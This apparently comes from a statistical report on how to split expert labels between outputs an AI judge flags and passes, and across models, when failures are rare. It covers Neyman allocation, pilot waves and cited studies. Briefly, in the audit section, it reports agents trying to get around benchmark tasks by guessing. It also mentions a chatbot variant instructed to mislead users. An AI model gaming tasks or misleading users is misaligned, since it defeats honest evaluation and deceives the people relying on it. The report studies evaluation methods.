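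For A this is 49 × 0.467, or about 23 non-failures per failure. The two answers differ mainly because the simpler rule uses the flag rate in place of the failure rate. The paper derives that rule for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to one, which makes the two rates nearly equal, but A's flag rate is almost twice its failure rate.

In practice, the simpler rule does almost as well as the full formula. With 500 labels, the simpler rule gives 40 failures and 460 non-failures, and the full formula gives 21 and 479. The variance under the simpler rule is only 2% higher than under the full formula, whereas an equal split of 250 and 250 would make the variance 84% higher. The simpler rule also gave shorter intervals than an equal split in Lee and colleagues' simulations.

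The larger obstacle is that an evaluator can't pick out 21 failures before labeling. Finding 21 of model A's failures by labeling random outputs would take about 1,050 labels. Labeling only flagged outputs would make the judge's measured sensitivity 100% whatever its true value, because every failure found that way is one the judge flagged.

Even if an evaluator could sample by true label, splitting by verdict would be better for A. The ideal 21 failures and 479 non-failures give a standard error of 0.73 points, compared with 0.28 for 150 flagged and 350 unflagged outputs, and 0.63 for 500 random labels with no judge. The 479 non-failures would include only about ten false alarms, too few to estimate precisely the specificity that the correction depends on, while 150 flagged outputs would include about 78. Lee and colleagues also find that a corrected judge can be less precise than human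 labels alone. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat human labelling, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. Their rule is most useful to an evaluator who already has labelled failures and non-failures and can choose how many of each to run through a new judge.

### Dividing the unflagged outputs

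If the evaluator can identify a subset of the unflagged outputs where missed failures are more common, Neyman allocation will assign more labels to it.

One way is to use the judge's confidence. Suppose that the judge gives a probability with each verdict, and that the tenth of A's unflagged outputs with the least confident verdicts contains 15 of the 20 missed failures. The best splits of 500 labels are then:

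| Group | Outputs | Failures | Labels to estimate the failure rate | Labels to estimate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 376 | 180 | 182 | 30 |
| Unflagged, least confident tenth | 962 | 15 | 116 | 171 |
| Other unflagged | 8,662 | 5 | 202 | 299 |

The standard error of the failure rate falls from 0.28 to 0.23 percentage points. The experts will find an average of 2.8 failures that the judge missed, instead of one, and the interval for sensitivity narrows from 55–99% to about 66–98%. Each of the three groups needs its own weight, as the flagged and unflagged groups did.

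A second judge can serve the same purpose. The evaluator runs it on everything the first judge passed and treats its flags as a separate group. If it flagged 204 of A's 9,624 unflagged outputs, including 12 of the 20 misses, the best split for estimating sensitivity would put about 70 labels in that group, and these would find four misses on average. The gain depends on how often the second judge repeats the first one's mistakes, and if it overlooked all the same failures, its flags would all be false alarms.

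The confidence scores can also be a poor guide to where the misses are. If the misses were spread evenly, with only 2 of the 20 in the least confident tenth, the 30, 171 and 299 split would estimate sensitivity with about 30% more variance than the plain 23 and 477 split. A third of the labels would have gone to that tenth, and each miss found elsewhere would represent more outputs.

### How much finer groups have gained in practice

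Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combine this kind of grouping with prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average score on all the outputs and corrects it by the average gap between expert and judge on the labelled ones. The stratified version makes the correction separately in each group. For averages such as a failure rate, they prove that its variance in large samples is no higher than that of the ungrouped method. Grouping should help most when the judge's accuracy differs between groups.

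If the judge answers only yes or no and outputs are grouped by its verdict, the correction changes nothing. Every output in a group has the same verdict, so the judge's average in the labelled sample always equals its average in the whole group. The method reduces to p·PPV + (1 − p)·FOR. A graded score can vary within each group, so the correction can still help, but the gain seems to be small. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, replayed the labelling of four datasets that already had complete human labels. In their main comparisons, they labelled a quarter of each dataset and divided the items into ten groups by judge score. With those groups in place, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

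Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a proportional split, which labels each group in proportion to its size. Other splits gave larger gains on some datasets but increased the error on others, where confident scores hid a lot of variation in the human labels. Three of their datasets measure how often people prefer one response to another. Such preferences aren't rare, so the groups' standard deviations probably differ much less than A's do. For A, where one standard deviation is 11 times the other, a proportional split would nearly triple the variance. Confident scores could still hide variation in A's labels, which is another reason to set a minimum number of unflagged labels.

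Kim (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by calculation in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*. In Kim's design, the judge rates every output and humans then rate some of them, with a higher sampling rate for the kinds of output where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. When the judge explains 80% of the variance in human ratings in one group and 10% in the other, this design needs up to 12.9% fewer human ratings than one sampling rate for all outputs. With 60% and 30%, the saving is just over 2%. But Kim assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups. In A's case, the expert labels vary far more among flagged outputs, and Neyman allocation needs about 66% fewer labels than a proportional split for the same precision.

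Active statistical inference, a method by Zrnic and Candès (2024), doesn't group outputs. As Fisch and colleagues describe it, each output has its own chance of receiving a human label, which is higher where the judge is less confident, and the analysis weights the labels to compensate. This hasn't clearly improved on grouping. Liu and colleagues evaluated 19 question-answering systems with a variant designed to withstand misleading confidence scores. It beat the same method with uniform sampling on 18 systems, but beat a proportional split within score groups on only four.

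The largest reported gains come from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), which uses "positive" to mean failure, as this report does. Its method estimates a model's failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and limits the last two to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This alone lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% against competing methods. Dividing the outputs into equal-sized groups by judge confidence, and labelling more outputs from the groups with more uncertain labels, increased the reduction to about 23% on a dataset of toxic comments and to over 30% on a dataset of unsafe model responses when labels were scarce.

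These figures include the effects of both grouping and limiting the judge's error rates, so grouping alone would probably gain less. The limits also add some bias. By Shen and colleagues' formula, an error in the limit on the false-positive rate does 49 times as much harm for model A as an equal error in the limit on sensitivity, the same ratio as under shared calibration.

### An audit that labelled 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts

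Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) faced this choice in a real audit, reported in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built AI judges, called scanners, to read transcripts of AI agents working on benchmark tasks and look for four flaws in the benchmarks: the agent could access the answer, its tools broke, it could pass by guessing, or the task left the answer format unclear. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran all four scanners and graded every transcript from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag.

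Because the team expected true violations to be rare, it sampled transcripts for the final test by verdict within each benchmark, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged where enough existed. Human graders reviewed 742 transcripts, counting each scanner's sample separately, and the analysis weighted every label by the inverse of its selection probability. The graders could see the scanners' output, which may have biased their grades towards the scanners' verdicts.

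According to the paper's plan, about 100 verified violations would be enough to estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within 8.5 points. With random sampling and a violation rate of 10%, finding that many would mean screening about 1,000 transcripts. The team sampled by verdict to find violations faster, but still missed the target for every flaw. The table shows how many violations the graders confirmed and each scanner's weighted sensitivity, with 95% intervals in brackets.

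| Flaw | Transcripts labelled | Confirmed violations | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flag from either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 333 | 62 | 70% (58–84%) | 42% (33–53%) | 75% (63–88%) |
| Unclear answer format | 163 | 20 | 25% (13–51%) | 45% (27–70%) | 61% (40–89%) |
| Guessing | 79 | 19 | 93% (80–100%) | 44% (29–64%) | 93% (79–100%) |
| Tool failure | 167 | 10 | 74% (42–100%) | 17% (0–46%) | 78% (45–100%) |

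Weighting lowered GPT-5.4's sensitivity on format violations from 70% (14 of 20 confirmed violations flagged) to 25%, because each of the six misses represents many transcripts that nobody labelled. The intervals are wide, and some are probably still too narrow. For example, GPT-5.4 missed only one confirmed guessing violation, and the log-odds formula widens its sensitivity interval there from 80–100% to roughly 64–99%.

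The equal split explains part of the problem. If GPT-5.4's estimated error rates are right, and we ignore the further division by benchmark, the best flagged share for estimating sensitivity was between 10% and 23%, depending on the flaw. Labelling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs raised the variance by roughly 30% to 65% compared with the best split. The target of 100 violations was also only a rough guide, because it assumes a random sample of violations. When outputs are sampled by verdict, the number of misses matters more, as it did for model A.

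The two models that ran the scanners got very different results from the same prompts. For unclear answer formats, a flag from either model caught 61% of violations, compared with 45% for the better model alone. This supports using a second judge's verdict to divide the unflagged outputs. For guessing, Sonnet added nothing to GPT-5.4. Repeated runs of GPT-5.4 on the answer-access scanner agreed much more closely than the two models generally did, so a different model is likely to be a more useful second judge than another run of the same one.

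These sensitivities pool transcripts from several agents, so they don't show whether a scanner was equally sensitive to each agent's violations. Context seems to have mattered. GPT-5.4 mistook one benchmark's customer-service conversations for leaks of the answer, while Sonnet did not. Scanners also flagged transcripts more often when the agent tried to get around the task, for example by guessing.

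Mohl and colleagues also calculate how many violation-free transcripts are enough to rule out a high violation rate. Ruling out a rate of 5% at 95% confidence takes 59 if the grader catches every violation and 119 if it catches half. They report 99 and 199 for a rate of 2.5%, but those numbers match a rate of 3%, and 2.5% would take about 120 and 240. A 5% limit is far too loose for a judge's unflagged outputs when failures are rare, though it may be strict enough for a whole benchmark. If an evaluator labelled 59 of A's unflagged outputs and found no failures, the judge could still have missed about 480 failures, and its sensitivity could be as low as 27%.

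## How many expert labels does each model need?

The number depends mainly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Telling a 2% failure rate from a 1% failure rate with 80% power takes about 2,300 expert labels per model if experts label randomly chosen outputs, or about 500 if the labels are split well between outputs the judge flagged and outputs it didn't. The figure of 500 assumes a judge as accurate as the running example's judge is on model A.

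### From a standard error to a number of labels

Evaluators usually report the difference between two failure rates. If experts label a separate sample for each model, the errors are independent and their variances add:

variance of the difference = r_A²/n_A + r_C²/n_C

Here n_A and n_C are the number of labels on each model, and r is a model's residual standard deviation, the uncertainty per label left after using the judge's verdicts. When the labels are split in the best way for estimating the failure rate, r is the sum of the two Neyman products from the previous section. For model A that is 0.0188 + 0.0438 = 0.0626, and dividing by √500 gives that section's standard error of 0.28 points.

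The same quantity can be written in terms of the failure rate and the judge's error rates:

r² = θ(1 − θ) × [√(Se(1 − Sp)) + √((1 − Se)Sp)]²

A label on a random output has variance θ(1 − θ), so the squared bracket is the fraction of the random labels that the evaluator still needs. This fraction is 0.20 for the judge on A and 0.54 on B, where the judge misses more failures. It ranges from 0 for a perfect judge to 1 for a judge that guesses. The failure rate doesn't appear in the bracket, so the judge saves the same share of labels on a safe model as on an unsafe one.

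A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of that, the true difference must be 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With equal numbers of labels on both models, each model therefore needs

n = 7.85 × (r_A² + r_C²) / (difference)²

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared, before rounding.

### Telling 2% from 1%

Suppose model C fails 1% of the time, and the judge has the same sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.98) on C as on A. In 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 288, of which 90 are failures, and misses 10 failures. The formula gives 463 labels per model. If the 10,000 outputs are a sample from a larger stream, their sampling error raises this to about 510. If the evaluator cares only about those 10,000 outputs, about 400 labels are enough, because the experts would label a third or more of the flagged outputs.

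The large saving in labels leaves few missed failures to estimate from. Of the 510 labels on each model, about 355 go to unflagged outputs, where the experts should find an average of 0.7 missed failures for A and 0.4 for C. In a third of such studies, they would find none for either model. The usual formula would then give a standard error for the difference of about 0.21 points instead of 0.36, making the evaluator too confident. Finding even five misses from A would take about 2,400 unflagged labels on average, as many as random labelling needs in total. The 510 is a planning figure from a large-sample formula, so with this few misses the actual power could differ noticeably from 80%.

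Each model needs more labels if the judge is worse or the difference in failure rates is smaller. If the judge caught only 60% of C's failures, each model would need about 790 labels instead of 510. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1% would require about 4,700 labels per model and far more than 10,000 judged outputs. Even if experts label every output, 10,000 per model are too few to distinguish 2% from 1.5%, because 80% power requires about 10,800.

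### How the method changes the number

The saving depends on how the evaluator draws and uses the labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for several ways of combining a judge with randomly chosen human labels. Applied to A and C, with flag rates treated as known, they give these numbers:

| Method | Labels per model |
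|---|---|
| Random labels, Rogan–Gladen correction | 4,200 |
| Random labels, prediction-powered inference | 3,300 |
| Random labels, no judge | 2,300 |
| Random labels, tuned prediction-powered inference | 1,500 |
| Labels split 30/70 between flagged and unflagged outputs | 460 |

When the items for expert labeling are chosen at random, the Rogan–Gladen correction and plain prediction-powered inference both give less precise estimates than using the expert labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is never more precise than plain prediction-powered inference in large samples. Tuned prediction-powered inference gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. For yes/no labels, the tuned method is equivalent in large samples to averaging the failure rates among flagged outputs (PPV) and unflagged outputs (FOR), weighted by the share of outputs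 in each group.

Chen and colleagues used about 50 human labels per comparison in a test on Chatbot Arena votes. Their 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned method and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen.

Kim gives a sample-size formula for the tuned case. Let n* be the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge, N the number of outputs the judge rates, and ρ² the squared correlation between judge and human ratings. Kim's condition rearranges to

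n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N)

For n* = 200, ρ² = 0.70 and N = 2,000, this gives 65 human ratings. Having the judge rate more outputs can't reduce that number below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. Extra judge ratings help more when ρ² is higher. With n* = 100, going from 200 to 400 judged outputs reduces the human ratings needed from 95 to 92 if ρ² is 0.1, and from 33 to 25 if it is 0.8.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends an equivalent formula and adds three rules of thumb from simulations: evaluators should aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, consider a judge below 0.2 too poor to use, and collect at least 30 human labels for each model or condition.

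These rules fit common outcomes better than rare failures. Thirty random labels on A would contain 0.6 failures on average. The correlation also falls as failures become rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. For a judge with Se 0.90 and Sp 0.98, ρ² is 0.42 on a model that fails 2% of the time, 0.27 at 1% and 0.16 at 0.5%. The judge would fail Arawjo's rule on the safest of the three models, even though sampling by verdict cuts the number of labels for that model to a fifth.

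### Dividing the labels between two models

Neyman allocation also applies to dividing labels between models. The best division makes an extra label equally useful on either model, which happens when each model's share is proportional to its r. In the running example, r is 0.0626 for A and 0.1030 for B, so A should get 38% of the labels and B 62%.

With 1,000 labels in total, this division gives the difference a standard error of 0.52 points, about 3% lower than the 0.54 points from 500 labels each. An evaluator would need to know both judge error rates in advance to calculate it. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites Cai and Rafi's result that estimating the division from a small pilot can give less precision than equal shares. Equal shares are therefore a sensible default for two models with similar failure rates.

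Unequal shares become worthwhile when one r is several times the other:

| Ratio of the larger r to the smaller | Share for the model with the larger r | Reduction in standard error against equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | 2% |
| 2 | 67% | 5% |
| 3 | 75% | 11% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% |

Very different failure rates can produce such ratios. If the judge is equally accurate on two models that fail 10% and 1% of the time, r differs by a factor of three, and the worse model should get three quarters of the labels. If instead both models fail equally often, but the judge is as accurate on one as it is on A and no better than guessing on the other, r differs by a factor of only 2.2. The judge has to be excellent on one model for the division of labels to matter much. With Se 0.99 and Sp 0.999 on one model and B's error rates on the other, the best division gives the second model 85% of the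 labels and reduces the standard error by 18%.

If the evaluator reports a ratio instead ("B fails half as often as A"), the relative error of each rate matters, so labels should be divided in proportion to r/θ. This favours the safer model, because its rate is harder to estimate in relative terms. For the models that fail 10% and 1% of the time, the safer one's share of the labels rises from 25% to 77%. The evaluator should therefore choose between the difference and the ratio before dividing the labels. For A and C, detecting that one rate is double the other takes about 480 labels per model, nearly the same as for the difference.

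Giving more labels to the well-predicted outputs can require far more labels overall than sampling all outputs at the same rate. Kim describes 1,000 outputs of two kinds, 500 each, where ρ² is 0.8 for the first kind and 0.3 for the second. The best design uses 94 human ratings, 33 on the first kind and 61 on the second. By Kim's formula, a single sampling rate for both would need about 101. A design with 150 ratings on the first kind and 45 on the second needs 195 for the same precision.

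### Comparing more than two models

Developers often compare several new models with a baseline, the model already in use. The baseline's error enters every comparison, while each new model's error enters only one, so extra labels help more on the baseline. With k new models and the same r for all, the total variance of the k differences is smallest when the baseline gets √k times as many labels as each new model.

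With nine new models, one baseline and 5,000 labels, the rule gives the baseline 1,250 labels and each new model about 417. Compared with 500 labels each, this lowers the standard error of every comparison with the baseline by about 11%, but raises it by about 10% for comparisons between two new models. If r differs between models, the baseline's share is proportional to √k times its r, and each new model's share is proportional to its own r.

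In a full ranking, every model appears in the same number of comparisons, so each model's best share of the expert labels is proportional to r alone. These shares are nearly equal unless the failure rates differ widely.

More comparisons also raise the chance that at least one difference will look significant by luck. Dividing the 5% significance level by nine to allow for nine comparisons raises the factor in the sample-size formula from 7.85 to about 13, so every model needs two thirds more labels. Arawjo shows the effect on a small scale by comparing eight prompts for sorting support tickets (28 pairs), with a correct answer known for every ticket. Corrected comparisons ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of repeated draws with 20 tickets, but in 97% with 80 tickets.

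### Using the same prompts for every model

When all models answer the same prompts, hard prompts affect every model, so part of the sampling error cancels in the difference between their failure rates. If A also fails on half of the prompts where C fails, using the same 10,000 prompts for both lowers the number of expert labels needed per model from about 510 to about 470, even when the experts label different answers for each model.

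The evaluator can also have experts label both models' answers to the same prompts. Arawjo requires this for paired comparisons because the paired corrections work only on items with human scores in every condition. With random labelling and the same overlap in failures, this shared labelling cuts the number of labels needed without a judge by about a third.

Sampling by verdict complicates this. If A's answer to a prompt is flagged and C's isn't, an expert who labels both spends one label on an unflagged answer that is almost certainly fine. Suppose the evaluator groups prompts by the pair of verdicts, splits the prompts among the four groups in the best way, and the judge's errors on the two answers are unrelated. The total for A and C then depends on how many failures they share:

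| Share of C's failures where A also fails | Total labels, both answers to each sampled prompt |
|---|---|
| 2% (unrelated failures) | 1,110 |
| 25% | 950 |
| 50% | 760 |

Labelling each model separately takes about 930 labels, so labelling in pairs saves labels only if the models share more than about a quarter of C's failures. That is plausible for two versions of the same model and less so for models from different developers. The second label may also be cheaper, since the expert has already read the prompt. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) develops a general method for this kind of choice. Given the costs and correlations of several measurements, the method calculates which to take together and which separately, including when the target is a difference between two averages.

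### The price of per-model calibration

With per-model calibration, the total number of labels grows in proportion to the number of models. At 463 labels each, two models need about 930 labels, ten need about 4,600 and twenty need about 9,300. With shared calibration, a few hundred labels would be enough for any number of models.

If the evaluator assumes that the judge errs equally on both models, even those few hundred labels are unnecessary for deciding which model is safer. The judge flags an average of 376 of A's outputs and 288 of C's, and a test on the flag counts alone would detect the difference about 93% of the time. Labels are then needed only to estimate J, which determines the size of the gap. The evaluator needs the 930 labels to compare the models without assuming equal error.

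Assuming that the judge errs equally on all models is risky when failures are rare. If its specificity differs by only 0.3 points between two models, the estimated difference in their failure rates shifts by about 0.34 points, according to the error formula for shared calibration. That shift is nearly as large as the 0.36-point standard error that the 930 labels were meant to achieve.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a compromise in which the evaluator calibrates the judge on one model and then has a small sample of every other model's outputs labelled. If the average gap between the labels and the calibrated scores is compatible with zero, the evaluator keeps the shared calibration. Otherwise the evaluator recalibrates or declines to report a rate for that model. In their main experiment, where GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, the calibration carried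 over to three variants of a chatbot but failed for a fourth that was instructed to mislead users. In a code generation test, it also failed for GPT-4o-mini, giving scores 6.5 points too high when that model judged its own code.

When failures are rare, checking the shared calibration on each model still takes many expert labels. The check compares the failure rate from shared calibration with the rate from the model's own labels, so those labels limit its precision. For model A, detecting a one-point bias with 80% power takes about 310 labels, two thirds of the per-model budget, even if the shared calibration is exact. With 100 labels, the check would reliably detect only biases of about 1.8 points or more, which is nearly as large as A's failure rate.

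Per-model calibration can take far fewer labels for graded scores. In a demonstration with simulated data, Arawjo compares two versions of a tool that writes feedback on practice job interviews, using 60 transcripts and a judge that favours long texts. The judge scores the version with shorter feedback 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale. After correction with 15 human labels per version, that version scores 1.43 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Graded scores vary from one output to the next, so most labels help estimate the judge's bias, whereas most labels on A's unflagged outputs only confirm that nothing is wrong.

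### What experts and judges cost

Judging more outputs reduces the sampling error in the flag rates but leaves the error from the expert labels unchanged. Landesberg and Narayan derive the cheapest balance between the two:

expert labels / judged outputs = √(cost of a verdict / cost of a label) × √(label variance / output variance)

One variance comes from a single label and the other from a single judged output. In the chatbot experiment, a reference label cost about 16 times as much as a judge verdict, and the formula gives 17 labels per 100 judged outputs. The experiment used 5, so its estimate was less precise than the budget allowed. When P models share one calibration on the same prompts, the best number of labels per prompt rises by a factor of √P, because every model benefits from the labels.

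An expert label costs far more than a GPT-5 verdict. If it costs about 200 times as much, the cheapest design for A and C is 10,000 judged outputs and about 510 labels per model. If it costs 5,000 times as much, the cheapest design is about 45,000 judged outputs and 470 labels, but it costs only about 5% less in total than the first design. With fewer than 463 labels per model, no number of judged outputs is enough to reach the required precision.

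Choi and colleagues examine when an AI judge reduces the number of human labels needed, comparing direct random labelling with calibrating the judge on separate samples of right and wrong answers. Using the judge required fewer human labels for only 6 of 56 pairs of judge and judged model on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and for none on its multimodal counterpart, MMMU-Pro. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, needed about 30% fewer labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 was right 84% of the time but would have needed four times as many labels as direct labelling. These figures exclude the cost of running the judge and the labels spent on finding enough right and wrong answers.

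The judge on A would fail this test too, yet it removes the need for most of the labels when the evaluator splits them by verdict. A negative result for one calibration method therefore doesn't show that the judge is useless.

Labels can also cost more for one model than for another, for instance if its answers are longer. The best share for each model is then proportional to r divided by the square root of its cost per label, so a model whose outputs take four times as long to check should get half as many labels as an otherwise identical one. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) treats a general version of this problem, where the many quantities to estimate differ in importance and labelling cost. Like the rule for r, its allocation depends on the variance that remains after using the AI's predictions.

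## How can labels be allocated when the judge's error rates are not yet known?

The best allocation depends on the judge's error rates, which are unknown before labelling starts. Suppose an evaluator can collect 1,000 expert labels across models A and B and wants to estimate the difference between their failure rates. Neyman allocation, which labels each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, gives 113 labels to A's flagged outputs, 265 to A's unflagged ones, 93 to B's flagged ones and 529 to B's unflagged ones. Calculating those figures requires each model's PPV and FOR, which the evaluator needs the labels to estimate. Using error rates measured on another model would assume that the judge errs equally on both.

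The usual solution is to label in waves. The evaluator roughly estimates the judge's error rates from a first batch, the pilot, then uses those estimates to decide where the remaining labels go.

### A two-wave design, step by step

Choi and colleagues give a concrete algorithm. Their groups are bands of a model's self-reported confidence, but the steps work equally well for groups defined by model and verdict:

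1. Run the judge on every output and sort the outputs by model and verdict. Two models give four groups.
2. Draw a random pilot from each group and have experts label it. Choi and colleagues use 10 outputs per group.
3. Estimate the share of failures in each group as q = (X + ½)/(m + 1), where X is the number of failures among the m pilot labels. The group's standard deviation is then √(q(1 − q)).
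4. Divide the remaining labels in proportion to each group's number of unlabelled outputs times its standard deviation, leaving no group out.
5. Draw the second wave at random from the outputs that the pilot left unlabelled, then combine the two waves and weight each group by its share of the model's outputs.

The added ½ in step 3 is a pseudo-count, which keeps the estimated standard deviation above zero when a pilot finds no failures.

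Averaging all the labels in a group introduces a slight bias, because the pilot's result affects how many labels follow. In a group where failures are rare, a pilot with unusually many failures attracts more second-wave labels, which dilute it. A pilot with unusually few attracts fewer and keeps more of its weight, so the average comes out slightly too low. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the pilot outputs only as themselves. With N outputs in the group, they estimate its share of failures as

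[X + (N − m) × (share of failures in the second wave)] / N

This is unbiased because, after the pilot, the second wave is an ordinary random sample of the remaining outputs. But the pilot labels contribute almost nothing to the estimate for those outputs. With 10 pilot labels per group, neither this loss nor the bias from simple averaging matters much, and in the running example that bias is below 0.1% of the estimate. With half the labels in the pilot, the formula would waste nearly half of them all. Combining the two waves' averages with weights fixed before the pilot is also unbiased and uses the labels from both.

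Choi and colleagues tested ways of allocating 200 labels on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, 80.5% of which were right, and repeated the draw 5,000 times. The typical error (root mean squared) was 4.56 percentage points with equal numbers from each confidence band, 2.46 with a proportional split and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the full answer key. Equal numbers were worse than ignoring the bands, since a plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Even a perfect pilot could have improved on the proportional split by only 0.05 points. A pilot could help more with Model A, because its best split is far more precise than a proportional one.

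### What a pilot of ten finds when misses are rare

Ten labels are enough for the flagged outputs. About nine times in ten, the pilot on A's flagged outputs will contain three to seven failures, which gives an estimated standard deviation between 0.47 and 0.50. The true value is 0.50.

Labeling ten unflagged outputs per model gives almost no information about the failures the judge missed. A sample of ten will contain no missed failure 98% of the time for A and 92% of the time for B. The formula in step 3 then estimates a false omission rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%, for both models, which is about 22 times A's actual rate and more than five times B's. If that estimate were correct, the judge would have missed about 437 of A's failures and had a sensitivity of about 30%. The stabilized figures should therefore be used only to guide the allocation and never appear in the results.

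With 500 labels for A, the algorithm assigns about 50 to flagged outputs and 450 to unflagged ones, but the best split for estimating the failure rate is 150 and 350. The standard error is 0.34 points if the evaluator averages both waves and 0.36 points if they use the unbiased formula.

The designs compare as follows with a total of 1,000 labels across both models. The pilot rows show a typical result, with no misses in the small pilot, and one miss for B and none for A in the large pilot.

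| Design | A flagged | A unflagged | B flagged | B unflagged | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best allocation, error rates known | 113 | 265 | 93 | 529 | 0.52 points |
| Half the labels in an equal pilot | 159 | 286 | 150 | 405 | 0.54 points |
| No pilot, 30/70 split for each model | 150 | 350 | 150 | 350 | 0.56 points |
| Pilot of 10 per group | 50 | 452 | 43 | 455 | 0.58 points |
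| No pilot, equal numbers | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0.64 points |

The small pilot does slightly worse than a sensible fixed split with no pilot. It finds no misses for either model, so the pseudo-count determines the allocation and the models get nearly equal numbers of labels. The large pilot, with 125 labels in each group, still finds no miss in A's unflagged sample 77% of the time, but it usually finds at least one in B's, which is enough to shift labels towards B.

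The small pilot's error does less harm if the aim is to estimate sensitivity, because its 50/450 split for A then gives a variance about 3% above the minimum, compared with 31% for the 150/350 split.

An evaluator who knows something about the judge can replace the ½ with a better guess. Suppose an earlier audit suggests a false omission rate of about 0.5%, and the evaluator gives that guess the weight of ten labels. If the pilot finds no misses, the estimated false omission rate for A is 0.05/20, or 0.25%, and the final split is about 142 and 358, close to the best split. A guess that is far too low would give the unflagged group too few labels, so the minimum number of unflagged labels is still necessary. Unlike a wrong assumption in shared calibration, a wrong guess here only reduces precision and does not bias the failure rate estimate.

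### Evidence from medical records

Epidemiologists face the same circularity when they check error-prone patient databases against paper charts. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* (Lotspeich, Amorim and colleagues, 2023) studies how an exposure, such as a treatment, relates to an outcome, such as an illness, when the database records both with errors. These errors may be differential, meaning that the error rate for one variable can depend on the other. In a comparison of AI models, the exposure is which model wrote the output and the outcome is whether the output failed. Evaluators have an easier problem because they know without error which model wrote each output.

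The paper simulates databases of 10,000 patients and compares five ways to choose 400 for checking:

- a simple random sample
- equal numbers of recorded cases and non-cases
- equal numbers from every combination of recorded exposure and recorded outcome (the balanced design)
- the best allocation, calculated from the true error rates
- a two-wave design, with 200 patients from the balanced design and 200 allocated using the error rates estimated from the first wave

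The aim is to estimate the log odds ratio, which compares the odds of the outcome with and without the exposure. The variance has no simple formula like Neyman's, so the paper finds the best allocation by a grid search. In one example with four groups, the search first tries every allocation in steps of 15 patients, with at least 10 in each group, and the best is 10, 115, 85 and 190. Searching near that allocation in steps of 5 and then 1 gives 11, 114, 84 and 191. The variance barely changes after the first round, so a rough search would have been enough.

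In most settings the two-wave design was nearly as precise as the best allocation. Its variance was up to 43% lower than that of the balanced design, up to 74% lower than with equal numbers of cases and non-cases, and up to 83% lower than with simple random sampling. In one setting, 10% of unexposed patients had the outcome, and the database recorded it with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The standard error was 0.214 with two waves, 0.254 with the balanced design, 0.347 with equal numbers of cases and non-cases, and 0.516 with random sampling. Part of the difference between two waves and random sampling arises because only 10% of patients had the exposure, an imbalance that is absent when two models have equal numbers of outputs.

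The two-wave design loses its advantage over the balanced design when the recorded outcome is uninformative. When the database recorded the outcome no better than chance, the standard error was 0.248 with two waves and 0.240 with the balanced design, compared with 0.369 for both simple random sampling and sampling equal numbers of cases and non-cases. On real records of 2,012 HIV patients at a clinic in Nashville, with 200 checked, the two-wave design cut the variance by 86% compared with random sampling but only 14% compared with the balanced design.

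A third wave gave almost the same allocation and precision as two. The even split of labels between waves follows earlier work by McIsaac and Cook, who found that it balances getting a good first estimate against keeping enough labels to act on it.

The main obstacle to copying the method is that the first wave may lack some type of error, such as false negatives, as happened in model A's pilot. The grid search failed for this reason in 172 of 20,000 simulated studies, and Lotspeich and colleagues discarded those runs. With a balanced first wave of 500 labels for A and B, A's sample would lack false negatives in about three quarters of studies, so the evaluator would need a pseudo-count or a much larger first wave.

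Lotspeich and colleagues also plan an audit of 500 tuberculosis patients in an international HIV research network. They use an earlier audit of only 40 patients to design the first wave, then re-estimate the error rates before allocating the second. An old audit of the judge on another model could be used in the same way to allocate the first wave of labels. Shepherd, Han and colleagues (2022) carried out a multiwave design prospectively on real health records in *Multiwave validation sampling for error-prone electronic health records*, to study whether mothers' weight gain in pregnancy affects their children's risk of obesity and asthma.

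### Labelling until the interval is narrow enough

The designs so far fix the total number of labels. In *Adaptive Validation Design*, Collin, MacLehose and colleagues (2020) also let the results determine the total. They update a Bayesian estimate of the error rates after each batch and stop when the estimate meets criteria set in advance.

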